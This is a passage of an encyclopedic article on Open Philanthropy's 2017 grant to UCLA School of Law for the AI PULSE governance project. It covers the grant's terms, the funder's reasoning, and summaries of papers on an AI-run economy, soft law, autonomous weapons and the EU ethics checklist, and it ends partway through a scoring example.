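# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to UCLA School of Law for AI governance (the AI PULSE project)

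## The grant, its purpose and the funder's later account

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended a gift of $1,536,222 to the School of Law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for work on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions, public and private, that shape how people develop and use AI. Two UCLA professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, headed the project. The money supported research fellows, a workshop in 2018, a summer institute in 2019 and an online series of papers called AI PULSE. The page *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* on eScholarship, the University of California's open-access archive, lists 18 papers in the series from 2019 and 2020.

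Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, a month after the UCLA grant. On 18 November 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### The terms

According to Open Philanthropy's one-paragraph public description of the gift, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Parson and Re planned to spend it on two fellows, employed for three years, who would do academic research, write papers and run meetings and workshops. Spread evenly over three years, the gift comes to about $512,000 a year. Helen Toner was the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposal. Someone else wrote the description, and Toner and UCLA staff reviewed it before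 publication.

Open Philanthropy published no budget, forecast of results or criteria for judging whether the grant succeeded. The foundation's own record of the grant, Good Ventures' *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, does not include them either. The largest cost can be roughly estimated from a job advertisement, UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy*, which offered a full-time, two-year post from autumn 2017 at about $90,000 a year plus benefits. Two fellows for three years at that salary would cost $540,000, or 35% of the gift. That would leave just under $1 million for benefits, events and everything else, and how UCLA divided it is not public.

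Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had made a separate grant to the same school for Parson's work on climate engineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017) gives the amount as $776,095, about half the size of the AI grant. The plan was nearly identical: one or two fellows for three years, papers, meetings and workshops. For the climate grant, the funder posted Parson's proposal, named policymakers as people the project would meet, and said it hoped to influence future policy. It did none of these things for the AI grant, so outsiders know less about that grant.

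### The recipients

The project was based at the Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE), which the law school set up in 2009. PULSE studies how scientific claims come to count as facts in law and policy. Before it took up AI, it had worked on forensic evidence, research on implicit bias and the science in climate disputes, according to UCLA School of Law's *The Science of Solid Policy*. When the gift arrived, Jennifer Mnookin, a co-founder of PULSE, was dean of the law school and directed PULSE with Re.

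Parson came from environmental law. He has worked or consulted for the White House science office, the US Congress's technology assessment office and the UN Environment Programme, according to UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Law Media Advisory*. His article *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), published shortly before the grant, partly explains why a scholar of pollution and climate policy would turn to AI. It starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, put forward in 1980. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well, but by the time the harms are clear, companies and users have a stake in it and resist control.

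Parson thought the dilemma was real but often avoidable, because what regulators know and can control varies from case to case. A new engine may emit familiar pollutants, so regulators can understand the risk early. Nuclear accidents are much harder to predict, but strict precaution is politically easy because the plants are few, widely feared and run by technically competent organisations. In Parson's account, AI has neither advantage. Parson placed it among "weakly defined technologies", with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and climate engineering. One name covers many different activities, and the risks depend on what people choose to do with them, so a rule aimed at the name tends to cover too much or too little.

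Parson's remedy had two parts. To improve knowledge, he proposed risk assessment that is more exploratory and speculative than scientific practice normally allows, to map possible paths to harm and set bounds on them. To improve control, he argued for acting earlier, accepting some excess caution, and writing rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. He conceded that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical ones and raise problems of accountability. The UCLA project closely fits the first part. UCLA School of Law told fellowship applicants to expect "careful, critical advance thinking about large-scale potential impacts", and warned them against both colourful fiction and a focus on relatively immediate consequences. Many of the later papers dealt with what lay between those two, which AI PULSE called the middle range.

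Re is a specialist in criminal procedure, federal courts and constitutional law who had clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy at the US Supreme Court. The University of Virginia School of Law, announcing his later appointment there, traced his interest in technology to digital search cases at the Department of Justice and his interest in judicial discretion to his clerkships. It also said he had studied AI in judicial decision-making at PULSE. One of the project's leaders therefore worked on regulating hazards and the other on how judges decide, and neither was an AI researcher. The fellowship advertisement partly made up for this by encouraging applicants with experience in machine learning or computer science.

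### Why pay for research before knowing what to recommend

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI rested on a concept of its own, "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, defined it a year before the grant. As Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put it, this is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. A more detailed definition gave three ways to qualify:

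- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- AI-based surveillance, weapons or other technology powerful enough to drive such a transition itself.

None of these requires a machine that matches people at every task. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and to include systems with narrow abilities if their effects were large enough. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and stressed how uncertain any such estimate was.

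The law school took up the term in its announcement of the gift, where Parson spoke of the effects of "so-called transformative AI". The examples nearby were face and voice recognition, translation and medical diagnosis, which are much smaller changes than an industrial revolution. They were probably chosen because they were familiar to readers, but they leave it unclear how closely the law school and Open Philanthropy agreed on the scale of change they had in mind.

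In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky also described the policy work he wanted to fund. He hoped institutions with strong policy expertise would think through different scenarios, work out how governments and companies should respond, and look for signs that a given scenario was becoming more likely. He argued that a funder in a young field must often choose groups for their leadership and mission, since immediate plans for impact may not exist. He also worried that publicity about AI risk could do harm by leading to crude media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. A grant to two established professors, with few stated deliverables and mostly academic output, is consistent with these views, though Open Philanthropy never gave them as its reasons for choosing UCLA.

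Open Philanthropy's fullest statement of its reasoning came three years after the grant, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) by Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI governance and policy. Muehlhauser explained that it was hard to find intermediate goals that would clearly improve the outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare. In such cases the funder did not know whether the effect of success would be positive or negative, which Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty".

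A footnote to Muehlhauser's review shows what this does to the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that a third of the chance of achieving nothing was really a chance of doing damage. The grant has a 40% chance of no effect, a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and the same 40% chance of 100 units of benefit. The expected value becomes

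0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, yet the grant is worth half as much. If the chance of harm reached 40%, the expected value would be zero. Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based": it accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. That approach can absorb a lot of grants that do nothing, but far fewer that backfire, and Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty was often enough to rule a goal out.

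Muehlhauser's example stops there, but extending it shows why research looked attractive. If a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant would be harmful, the funder would decline it in the bad 20% of cases, and the expected value would return to 40 units. In this idealised case the study is worth 20 units, as much as the grant itself without it. In practice, a law review article seldom settles whether a policy would help or hurt, and even a correct answer is worth nothing if no decision-maker sees it. Still, research that might show which goals were worth pursuing came first among the kinds of work Muehlhauser said the funder favoured.

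Muehlhauser's caution is in some tension with Parson's earlier argument that deep uncertainty about a powerful technology calls for more willingness to control it early. Muehlhauser saw the same uncertainty as a reason not to back any policy, because the control itself might be the mistake. Parson's adjustable rules partly answer this concern, since a regulator can loosen a rule that turns out badly. They help less where the damage is hard to reverse, for example if a less careful country has already taken the lead in AI.

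### The funder's account since 2020

Muehlhauser's review is also the closest thing to a public assessment of the UCLA grant, though it falls well short of one. A table in the footnotes lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly to support AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated that more than 90% of the UCLA money went to that purpose. Only two other grants from 2017 and one from any earlier year were above 90%, so UCLA was among the first recipients of money meant almost wholly for AI governance. The other two 2017 grants supported Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

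Dafoe and Danzig each received further funding in 2018, but the table lists no second grant for UCLA. Muehlhauser also gave examples of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including studies of how countries might cooperate on AI, analyses of semiconductor supply chains, newsletters and a seminar series for congressional staff. He listed a 2018 work by Danzig but no AI PULSE papers.

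This is weak evidence that Muehlhauser found the UCLA work disappointing. He offered only "some examples", chosen whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded the work, so the list was not a report on grantees. He presumed that even the works he named had only a very small effect. His last entry covers various unnamed efforts to find, train and connect people new to the field, and to build institutions that do so. It could include the UCLA fellowships and summer institute, though nothing shows that he had them in mind.

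There are also innocent explanations for the lack of a renewal. A three-year plan that began in 2017 would have run until 2020, the year of the review, so a second grant may not yet have been due. Re left for Virginia that year. According to UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020), UCLA had also opened an Institute for Technology, Law and Policy in January 2020, with Re as co-director and $10.25 million over five years from other donors. It is unknown whether the school ever asked Open Philanthropy for more money. There is no sign that the funder made another AI grant to the law school after 2020, but that doesn't prove there was none.

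In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen discussed the funder's early grants in general terms in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They recalled that when Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome, so it supported academic research, new institutions to study possible policies, and the training of people. Grantees had wide freedom to follow approaches they found promising, and many of them disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen called "a feature of our approach, not a bug". This description fits the UCLA grant well, including its lack of targets. However, Berger and Oehlsen were leaders of the organisation defending its whole portfolio eight years after the UCLA grant, and they did not mention UCLA.

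## Papers on AI's effects between today's harms and superintelligence

The funder set few targets, so Parson and Re had to decide what the project would study. They tried out their choice at a UCLA workshop, "AI in Strategic Context", on 21 May 2018. Seven of the workshop papers came out in early 2019, with an introduction by Parson, Re and the project's two fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide. The AI PULSE website launched with these eight pieces, and UCLA Law (2019) announced the site that March. The organisers had asked contributors to write for readers outside their disciplines and to speculate a little more than they would among academic peers.

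### The middle range

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) sorted most research on AI's social effects into two clusters. The larger dealt with applications already in use or expected soon, and with familiar legal problems such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and privacy. The smaller, though prominent in the press, dealt with existential risk, the danger that AI far more capable than people could end human life or human autonomy. They thought both were important, but focused on the effects between them because fewer people were working on those, and because they hoped to use what lawyers had learned from governing energy, the environment and the internet.

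This middle range has an upper and a lower limit. At the upper limit, AI does not choose its own goals, and people still largely control how it is developed and used. The lower limit is a matter of scale. In 2019 AI mostly helped with decisions that some identifiable person or organisation already made, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a court's ruling. Parson and colleagues put this down to what companies could readily sell at the time, and described three ways in which AI could outgrow it:

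- AI does a familiar task on such a scale that the effect changes in kind, for example by taking power away from the people who now decide.
- AI steers outcomes that no single actor decides today, such as those of markets, social norms or the international system.
- AI does something that nobody does now, because no person or organisation could imagine it or carry it out.

Their examples included AI that coordinates production on a larger scale than any company, AI that takes over some of the work of legislators or judges, and AI that changes what people want. The last kind could be used to promote healthier living as easily as political obedience. They expected the first effects of AI to be mainly beneficial, since people would be buying products they wanted. They were more concerned about AI that affected people outside the transaction, or that spread into government and other areas without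 a market.

The middle range is also hard to study. Parson and colleagues explained in their abstract that scholars can examine the record of present harms, and can reason about superintelligence by assuming that its technical properties will outweigh everything else. Neither method works well for the effects in between. Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and hard to change later, adds to the difficulty. Parson had earlier pointed out that AI is weakly defined. He and his colleagues added that it can transform many other fields at once, and that even experts often cannot explain how a system reaches its results.

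They therefore proposed to study the decisions of the people who develop, train and deploy AI, including what those people want, what they can do, and how they respond to one another. Profit would only partly explain these decisions, because the leading companies were rich enough to pay for speculative research and had to please a small pool of sought-after researchers, while some Chinese firms worked under government influence. This approach eases Collingridge's dilemma somewhat, because researchers can examine a company's incentives before its products do any damage. It helps least with things that nobody does yet, because the people who will decide to do them may not be in their roles yet.

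The upper limit is imprecise because human control is a matter of degree. Parson and colleagues conceded that its extent could be ambiguous in practice. For example, if a system assigned every hospital bed in a country, officials might be able to switch it off but have little real choice about what it did, because they did not understand its decisions and the hospitals would stop working without it. Such a system could move beyond the middle range without any technical change, just because people came to depend on it. The limit is easier to defend if it is based on where an AI system's goals come from rather than on whether anyone can still intervene.

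### Could AI run an economy?

The project's fullest example of a middle-range effect is *Max*, which Parson published in February 2020 after discussing an early version at the workshop. In it, Parson asked whether an AI system of that name could run an economy better than markets do.

The question revived an argument from the early twentieth century. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that central planners could never match markets, because the information they needed existed only in market prices. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek answered that even if this was possible in theory, real economies had far too many local, fast-changing details for planners to keep up. In work published after his death, Lange claimed that computers had made the problem easy. Parson thought nobody could settle the argument,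 because each side relied on a guess about future technology.

Parson got around this by assuming that Max has unlimited computing power, but not that it has unlimited data. He also assumed that people still choose what to buy, goods are still scarce, many people still work, and firms still exist. These assumptions kept the imagined economy close enough to the real one to be useful for present decisions. He then compared three designs.

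Quantity Max sets each firm's supplies and output, like an old-fashioned planner. Parson rejected it because managers would have information that Max lacked and could use it to cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat workers, a problem that more computing power would not solve. Price Max sets all prices and leaves firms to respond, which restores the profit motive, but it has to calculate from scratch much of what markets already reveal. Parson preferred Pigovian Max, which lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy to reflect the effects on everyone else. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes.

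Suppose, for example, that a can of solvent costs $10 to make, a buyer would pay up to $14 for it, and its fumes do $6 of harm to the neighbours. In an ordinary market the sale goes ahead. The buyer and seller together gain $4 and the neighbours lose $6, leaving society $2 worse off. A $6 tax raises the full cost to $16, so the sale does not happen. If the fumes did only $1 of harm, a $1 tax would leave a gain of $3 and the sale would go ahead. Max could even take part of that $3 as general revenue without stopping the sale, though this would require knowing the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Parson saw this as a way to raise tax revenue without discouraging useful trade, but one that would require close scrutiny of everyone's preferences.

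Parson's answer to the question was a qualified yes. Given his strong assumptions, an AI-run economy was plausible, and Pigovian Max might keep the advantages of markets while correcting pollution and monopoly. This version of Max looked more like a very thorough regulator than a replacement for the market. Parson thought that whether it would be good for people overall depended on the details.

Defenders of free markets have since revived Hayek's side of the argument. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that planning schemes such as Parson's ignore how property, prices and profit generate information in the first place. *Markets and Machines*, from the Montreal think tank IEDM, adds that much of what will matter in the future has not yet been imagined. Both points count more against Price Max than against Pigovian Max, which starts from real market prices, but they still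 have some force. Parson admitted that traders who expected Max to adjust a price might bargain less hard or try to game the adjustment. Max would also remove excess profits, and the hope of such profits is one reason people try new things. Parson suggested rewarding inventors with prizes and subsidies instead.

A political objection is harder to answer. To go beyond simple corrections, Max needs someone to define social welfare. Parson proposed reducing the choice to four settings: how much weight to give inequality, the future, risk, and things like the environment that consumption does not measure. A legislature or a jury of citizens could set them. But anyone who could tilt the system even slightly would have enormous power, and Parson called this the biggest risk in defining Max's goal. The four settings are too broad to favour one company in secret, but someone could hide a bias in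 the many obscure technical steps between them and an actual price. Max could also do harm openly. A state that taxed firms for making workers miserable might go on to tax people for being grumpy or for holding an unpopular religion.

Parson proposed transparency, rights of appeal and vigilance, which are sensible but modest safeguards for so much power. Better computing does not reduce the risk of capture either, since a more capable Max would be more valuable to capture. He also warned that large companies were already building similar planning systems for their own benefit, and that AI could keep increasing the power of whoever controlled it. He therefore called for large, early investment in AI designed for public purposes, because governments might not be able to convert commercial systems later.

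### Soft law while governments hold back

Max assumes a state willing to use a powerful new tool. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, looked at the more immediate problem of governing AI while the state does little. He expected only piecemeal regulation over the next few years. AI cut across industries and the remits of government agencies, and some of its possible harms, such as mass unemployment, fell under no agency's remit. The technology was changing faster than officials could write rules, its risks were uncertain, and governments did not want to fall behind foreign competitors.

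Marchant expected soft law to fill most of the gap. Soft law means standards, codes and principles that set expectations but that government does not directly enforce. The IEEE, a large engineering society, was already working on 14 standards for AI and related technologies. Experts meeting at Asilomar in California had agreed on 23 principles in 2017, and Google, Microsoft and IBM had published their own. Organisations can adopt and revise such rules quickly and apply them across borders. But Marchant acknowledged that only responsible companies comply, that the wording is often too vague to check compliance against, and that a company can sign up mainly to look good.

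He thought other institutions could supply some of the missing enforcement. Insurers could refuse liability cover to companies without proper risk management, research funders and journals could insist on good practice, and customers could demand certification. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company for deceiving the public if it publicly promised to follow a code and then broke it. A court could treat failure to meet a recognised standard as evidence of negligence. These measures work best on companies that need insurance, customers or a good reputation, and less well on companies that never promised to follow a code.

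The number of codes was also a problem. Researchers at Arizona State later counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period, according to Tech Monitor. Marchant proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee, which he compared to the conductor of an orchestra. It would collect every significant proposal, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems, and score programmes against their own goals. It would also host discussions, give the press and public reliable information, and bring the parties together to negotiate solutions. Because the committee could not compel anyone, it would do more to reduce confusion than to strengthen enforcement. Marchant left open who would pay for and staff it, and how it would earn trust.

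His forecast that there would be no comprehensive regulation "for some time" held for about five years. The European Union's AI Act, which BIICL's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI, entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

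Marchant had thought that only a disaster might bring comprehensive regulation sooner, but Europe regulated without one. His prediction that soft law would sometimes "harden" into regulation was more accurate. BIICL traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Marchant had cited the Commission's plan for such guidelines as an example of governments choosing soft law. The guidelines supplied much of the Act's content, though Europe might have regulated without them. BIICL sees a similar development from soft law in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

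### Autonomous weapons and the credibility of threats

UCLA political scientists Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager applied the focus on decisions most formally. In *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (2019), they asked how weapons that reduce the cost of fighting would change the threats states make against each other.

A state can gain by threatening a war it would never fight if its opponent gives way, so the opponent has reason to suspect a bluff. Political scientists have long argued that a threat is more convincing if it involves a sacrifice that bluffers would not want to make. A state can mobilise its forces, spending money it won't get back whether or not war follows. Or it can make it harder to back down, for example with a public promise that its leaders would be embarrassed to break. A small "tripwire" force near an enemy's border does both, because it is expensive to keep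 there and the deaths of its soldiers would make it politically hard to stay out of a war.

In the model, a state making a threat is willing to fight if

p × v − c > 0,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what is in dispute, and c is what the war would cost it. Take a dispute worth 50 units to a strong state that has a 90% chance of winning. If a conventional war would cost it 60 units, the result is 0.9 × 50 − 60 = −15, and any threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons reduce the cost to 20, the result is 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25, and the state is willing to fight.

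Sterbenz and Trager concluded that when the weaker side in a conflict cannot retaliate strongly, the strong state's threats become easier to believe, so it needs to sacrifice less to prove that it is serious. It may also press minor disputes that were not worth a war before. Some older signals stop working. Sending cheap machines costs little, tripwire forces seem out of proportion, and private diplomacy carries less weight because a very powerful state risks little if talks fail. They expected strong states to rely more on a reputation for carrying out threats, which could lead to more wars because neither side wants to be seen backing down.

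Conflicts between equally powerful states change much less. The main cost to each state is the damage the enemy can do to its home territory, and its own cheaper weapons do not reduce that damage. If the cost in the example stays at 60, a fleet of drones at the border does not show that the state would accept it. States would still need costly signals, and putting soldiers' lives at risk might become an even stronger signal as it became rarer.

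Sterbenz and Trager's argument is theoretical, and they left the testing to others. To show that using force had become less dangerous for a country's own forces, they noted that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, whereas it had lost 10% of its aerial personnel in Vietnam. But people flew those drones by remote control, so the comparison shows the effect of taking pilots out of the aircraft, not the effect of autonomy. Autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to act without a communications link, which Sterbenz and Trager discussed more briefly. Fast weapons might make it tempting to strike first, or might react to each other in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market. Such weapons might also avoid mistakes that people make under stress. Sterbenz and Trager also suggested that credible deterrence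 might require weapons able to act after their government had been destroyed. Nobody would be left to control those weapons, so they barely fit the project's definition of the middle range.

### The other workshop papers

The remaining five papers varied in how closely they kept to the middle range. *One Shot Learning In AI Innovation* (Ram, 2019) was the closest to present harms. Ram looked at systems that learn a new category from a few examples by drawing on categories they already know. She warned that bias and trade secrecy in the earlier training could carry over unseen, with particular risks in criminal cases. In *Genetically Modified Organisms*, Grotto drew lessons for AI from the political conflict over genetically modified crops, which ended in different policies in the United States and Europe.

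Parson and colleagues summarised the other three papers in their introduction. Panagia argued that algorithms order relations among people and things, and are not just tools with which some people dominate others. Osoba suggested that regions have distinct "technocultures" around AI, which would keep causing friction between their regulations. Lempert sketched one future in which widespread AI restricts what people can do with their lives and another in which it expands their options, and asked which features of algorithms might push a society toward either one.

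### Readers and later use

The 18 items in the AI PULSE series are the introduction and seven papers from the workshop, Parson's "Max", and nine pieces from the 2019 summer institute. They drew 1,378 requests between January and April 2025, according to eScholarship's *History by Item for January through April, 2025* (2025). Marchant's paper accounted for 557 of these, or 40%, while the other six workshop papers drew 158 in total. "Max" had 56, Sterbenz and Trager's paper had 50, and Lempert's had nine.

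These figures show continuing interest in one paper more than in the project as a whole. They are weak evidence of influence, because a request doesn't show that anyone read the paper, let alone agreed with it or used it. Some of Marchant's lead may come from a title that matches a common search term. The count also covers only four months on one website, and eScholarship calls it approximate. It leaves out copies elsewhere, including the version of "Max" that IEDM cited, which Parson reissued through the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, in October 2020.

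There are a few signs of specialist interest. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* on its website. In the same four months, the series received 22 visits from that site and 23 from the site of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, according to eScholarship's *History by Referrer for January through April, 2025* (2025).

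There is no evidence that governments used this work, and any influence would be hard to credit to the grant. Marchant kept working on soft law, and *How Soft Law Is Used in AI Governance* (Gutierrez and Marchant) describes how he and a colleague used the Arizona State database to study ways to make it more effective. But his main proposal, for coordinating committees, was older than the UCLA project. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) dates the idea to 2015, two years before Open Philanthropy's grant.

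## The 2019 Summer Institute on AI and Society

The other nine items in the AI PULSE series began at the Summer Institute on AI and Society, held in Edmonton, Canada, from 21 to 24 July 2019. The 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students who attended split into eight groups, and each group had about a day and a half to produce something. In *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) introduced the results and explained why they had organised the event this way.

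AI PULSE and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) co-sponsored the institute, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) hosted it. Amii's interview *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019) traces the idea to Parson's sabbatical at the University of Victoria, where he learned that CIFAR wanted to extend its support from technical AI research to social effects and regulation. He wrote a proposal with Alona Fyshe of the University of Alberta and Dan Lizotte of the University of Western Ontario, who both worked on the technical side of AI. The amount of Open Philanthropy's money that went into the event is not public.

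Of the three organisers, Parson was mainly interested in AI's effects five, ten or 20 years ahead, while Fyshe and Lizotte cared more about ethical guidelines that people working in machine learning could follow now. Most of the groups ended up closer to what Fyshe and Lizotte wanted.

### How the institute worked

The institute took place just before a summer school on deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the two shared a programme on 24 July. The institute set aside 30 places for graduate students and early-career researchers, according to Amii's *Summer Institute for AI Learning Announced* (2019).

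The first day gave everyone a common grounding. Experts gave short briefings on whatever they thought a person had to know to take part in the debate, in four sessions:

- **Technical advances:** deep learning, reinforcement learning and the processing of human language. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, was one of the speakers.
- **Current controversies:** AI in policing and in the armed forces, biased data, and software that makes predictions about students and job applicants. Elana Zeide, one of the project's fellows, covered the last of these.
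- **Governance:** the history of worries about automation, Marchant's case for soft law, corporate ethics boards and their limits, and companies' internal controls.
- **Medium-term and larger issues:** facial recognition, the values embedded in navigation systems, the interaction of technology and culture, and the social effects of different ways of designing algorithms.

After that, the organisers gave up most of their control. Anyone, however junior, could propose a project by posting a statement online and making a short pitch to the room. The organisers asked only that projects be important, not repeat existing work, and have a chance of making progress in the time available. A project could be a research paper, a newspaper article, teaching material, a policy proposal or a work of art. Participants proposed twelve projects and chose eight by deciding which ones they wanted to work on.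 The groups met briefly every half-day to report progress and ask each other for help.

Parson and colleagues had two main reasons for this design. They thought that understanding AI's effects required more than one discipline, but that experts from different fields tend to talk politely past each other unless they have a shared task. And because the problem would last for decades, they wanted junior and senior people to work on it as equals. They justified the quick publication by arguing that knowledge was changing so fast that on such questions "rigor and completeness may be the enemy of progress".

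The papers came out on 26 September 2019, nine weeks after the institute. The organisers called this way of publishing "explicitly half-baked" and warned that the papers were provisional starting points for discussion. The University of California's archive labels the introduction and at least one of the group papers "Peer reviewed", but the organisers' warning is a better guide to their status.

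### The critique of the EU's ethics checklist

Two of the groups happened to address the same weakness of soft law, the vagueness that Marchant had acknowledged. The published lists of ethical principles for AI overlapped but did not quite match, and they were so general that an engineer could not easily tell what to do differently.

The EU expert group's guidelines of April 2019, which later influenced the AI Act, were one attempt to close that gap. They set seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They ended with a checklist that developers could use to assess their own systems. The Commission opened a pilot phase in late June, as AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reported, so the Edmonton group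 was criticising a draft that companies had only just begun to try.

*From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand* (2019) explains why the group thought the voluntary guidelines deserved its attention. The guidelines aimed to set a universal standard of care for developers, and they came from experts chosen by a regulator, so they were likely to shape later law. The EU's data protection rules had already affected companies far outside Europe.

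The group objected mainly to checklists themselves, based on a comparison with aviation and space flight. A pilot's checklist works because engineers know how the aircraft operates, how it tends to fail, and what everyone is trying to protect. The list guards against human error in a complicated but familiar setting, where a pilot might forget a step. AI developers often do not know what the steps are. According to Parson and colleagues, the group also found many items seriously ambiguous, so a company could tick them all and gain false confidence.

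The group expected companies' use of the list to make this worse. A firm might hand it to its lawyers, who would look for answers they could defend later, and the wider discussion the guidelines were supposed to start would never happen. Companies, or worse, regulators and judges, might then treat completing the list as a safe harbour that protects a company from blame. The group also thought the list was unlikely ever to lead a company to drop an attractive project, although a real ethical filter must sometimes do that.

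The safe-harbour argument complicates the case for soft law. Marchant had hoped that courts would treat failure to meet a recognised standard as evidence of negligence. But if courts give a standard that much weight, a company that meets it will claim to have been careful, even if the standard is poor. Whether soft law makes companies safer or only helps them defend themselves in court therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the standard.

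The aviation comparison is less convincing as a permanent objection to checklists. Some AI failures are already familiar, such as face recognition that makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and a checklist can remind developers to test for them. The group itself called the checklist premature, and it thought the broader "guiding questions" in the same EU document would keep people alert to ethical problems.

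A member of the EU expert group shared this suspicion. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, the member called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but still considered them the best in the world. The member also called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

The EU kept the checklist after a six-month pilot, and the expert group presented a final version on 17 July 2020 (Wahl 2020, *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*). It had the same seven requirements and was still a tool for self-assessment. AI4Europe's *ALTAI tool* describes a prototype web version from University College Cork. According to EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy #ArtificialIntelligence*, the Commission welcomed the result as an "ethics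 checklist", and its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, called it a practical guide for developers.

The final list begins with an assessment of fundamental rights, which at least makes a company consider who might be harmed before it turns to the seven requirements. But the list is still ambiguous. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces a question about whether the organisation has processes to test, monitor, address and rectify possible infringements of free expression. A company with a thorough audit programme could answer yes, but so could one with a complaints address that nobody reads. There is no sign that the Edmonton critique influenced the revision. It is also hard to know whether companies misused the list as the group feared, because a firm can assess itself in private.

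### Turning principles into scores

The second group, by contrast, tried to make ethical assessment more exact. *Creating a Tool to Reproducibly Estimate the Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Jordan, Fazelpour and colleagues, sets out a draft procedure that an organisation could apply to any AI product. Three of the four people who had given the governance briefings, including Marchant, were co-authors.

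The procedure starts with a principle, such as the reduction of bias, and breaks it down into specific areas of concern. For each area, the assessor asks questions about practices that someone could actually observe. Each answer gets a mark on a scale, each question has a weight, and the weighted marks add up to a score for the principle:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a is the mark for an answer and w is the weight of the question. Jordan and colleagues tried this out on two principles, human rights and bias, and proposed extending it to others such as safety and explainability.

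A made-up case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose an employer is comparing two hiring tools on bias, with marks from 0 to 4:

| Question | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer compare error rates across groups? | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Did the developer record where the training data came from? | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Can a rejected applicant ask a person to review the decision? | 1 | 0 | 4 |

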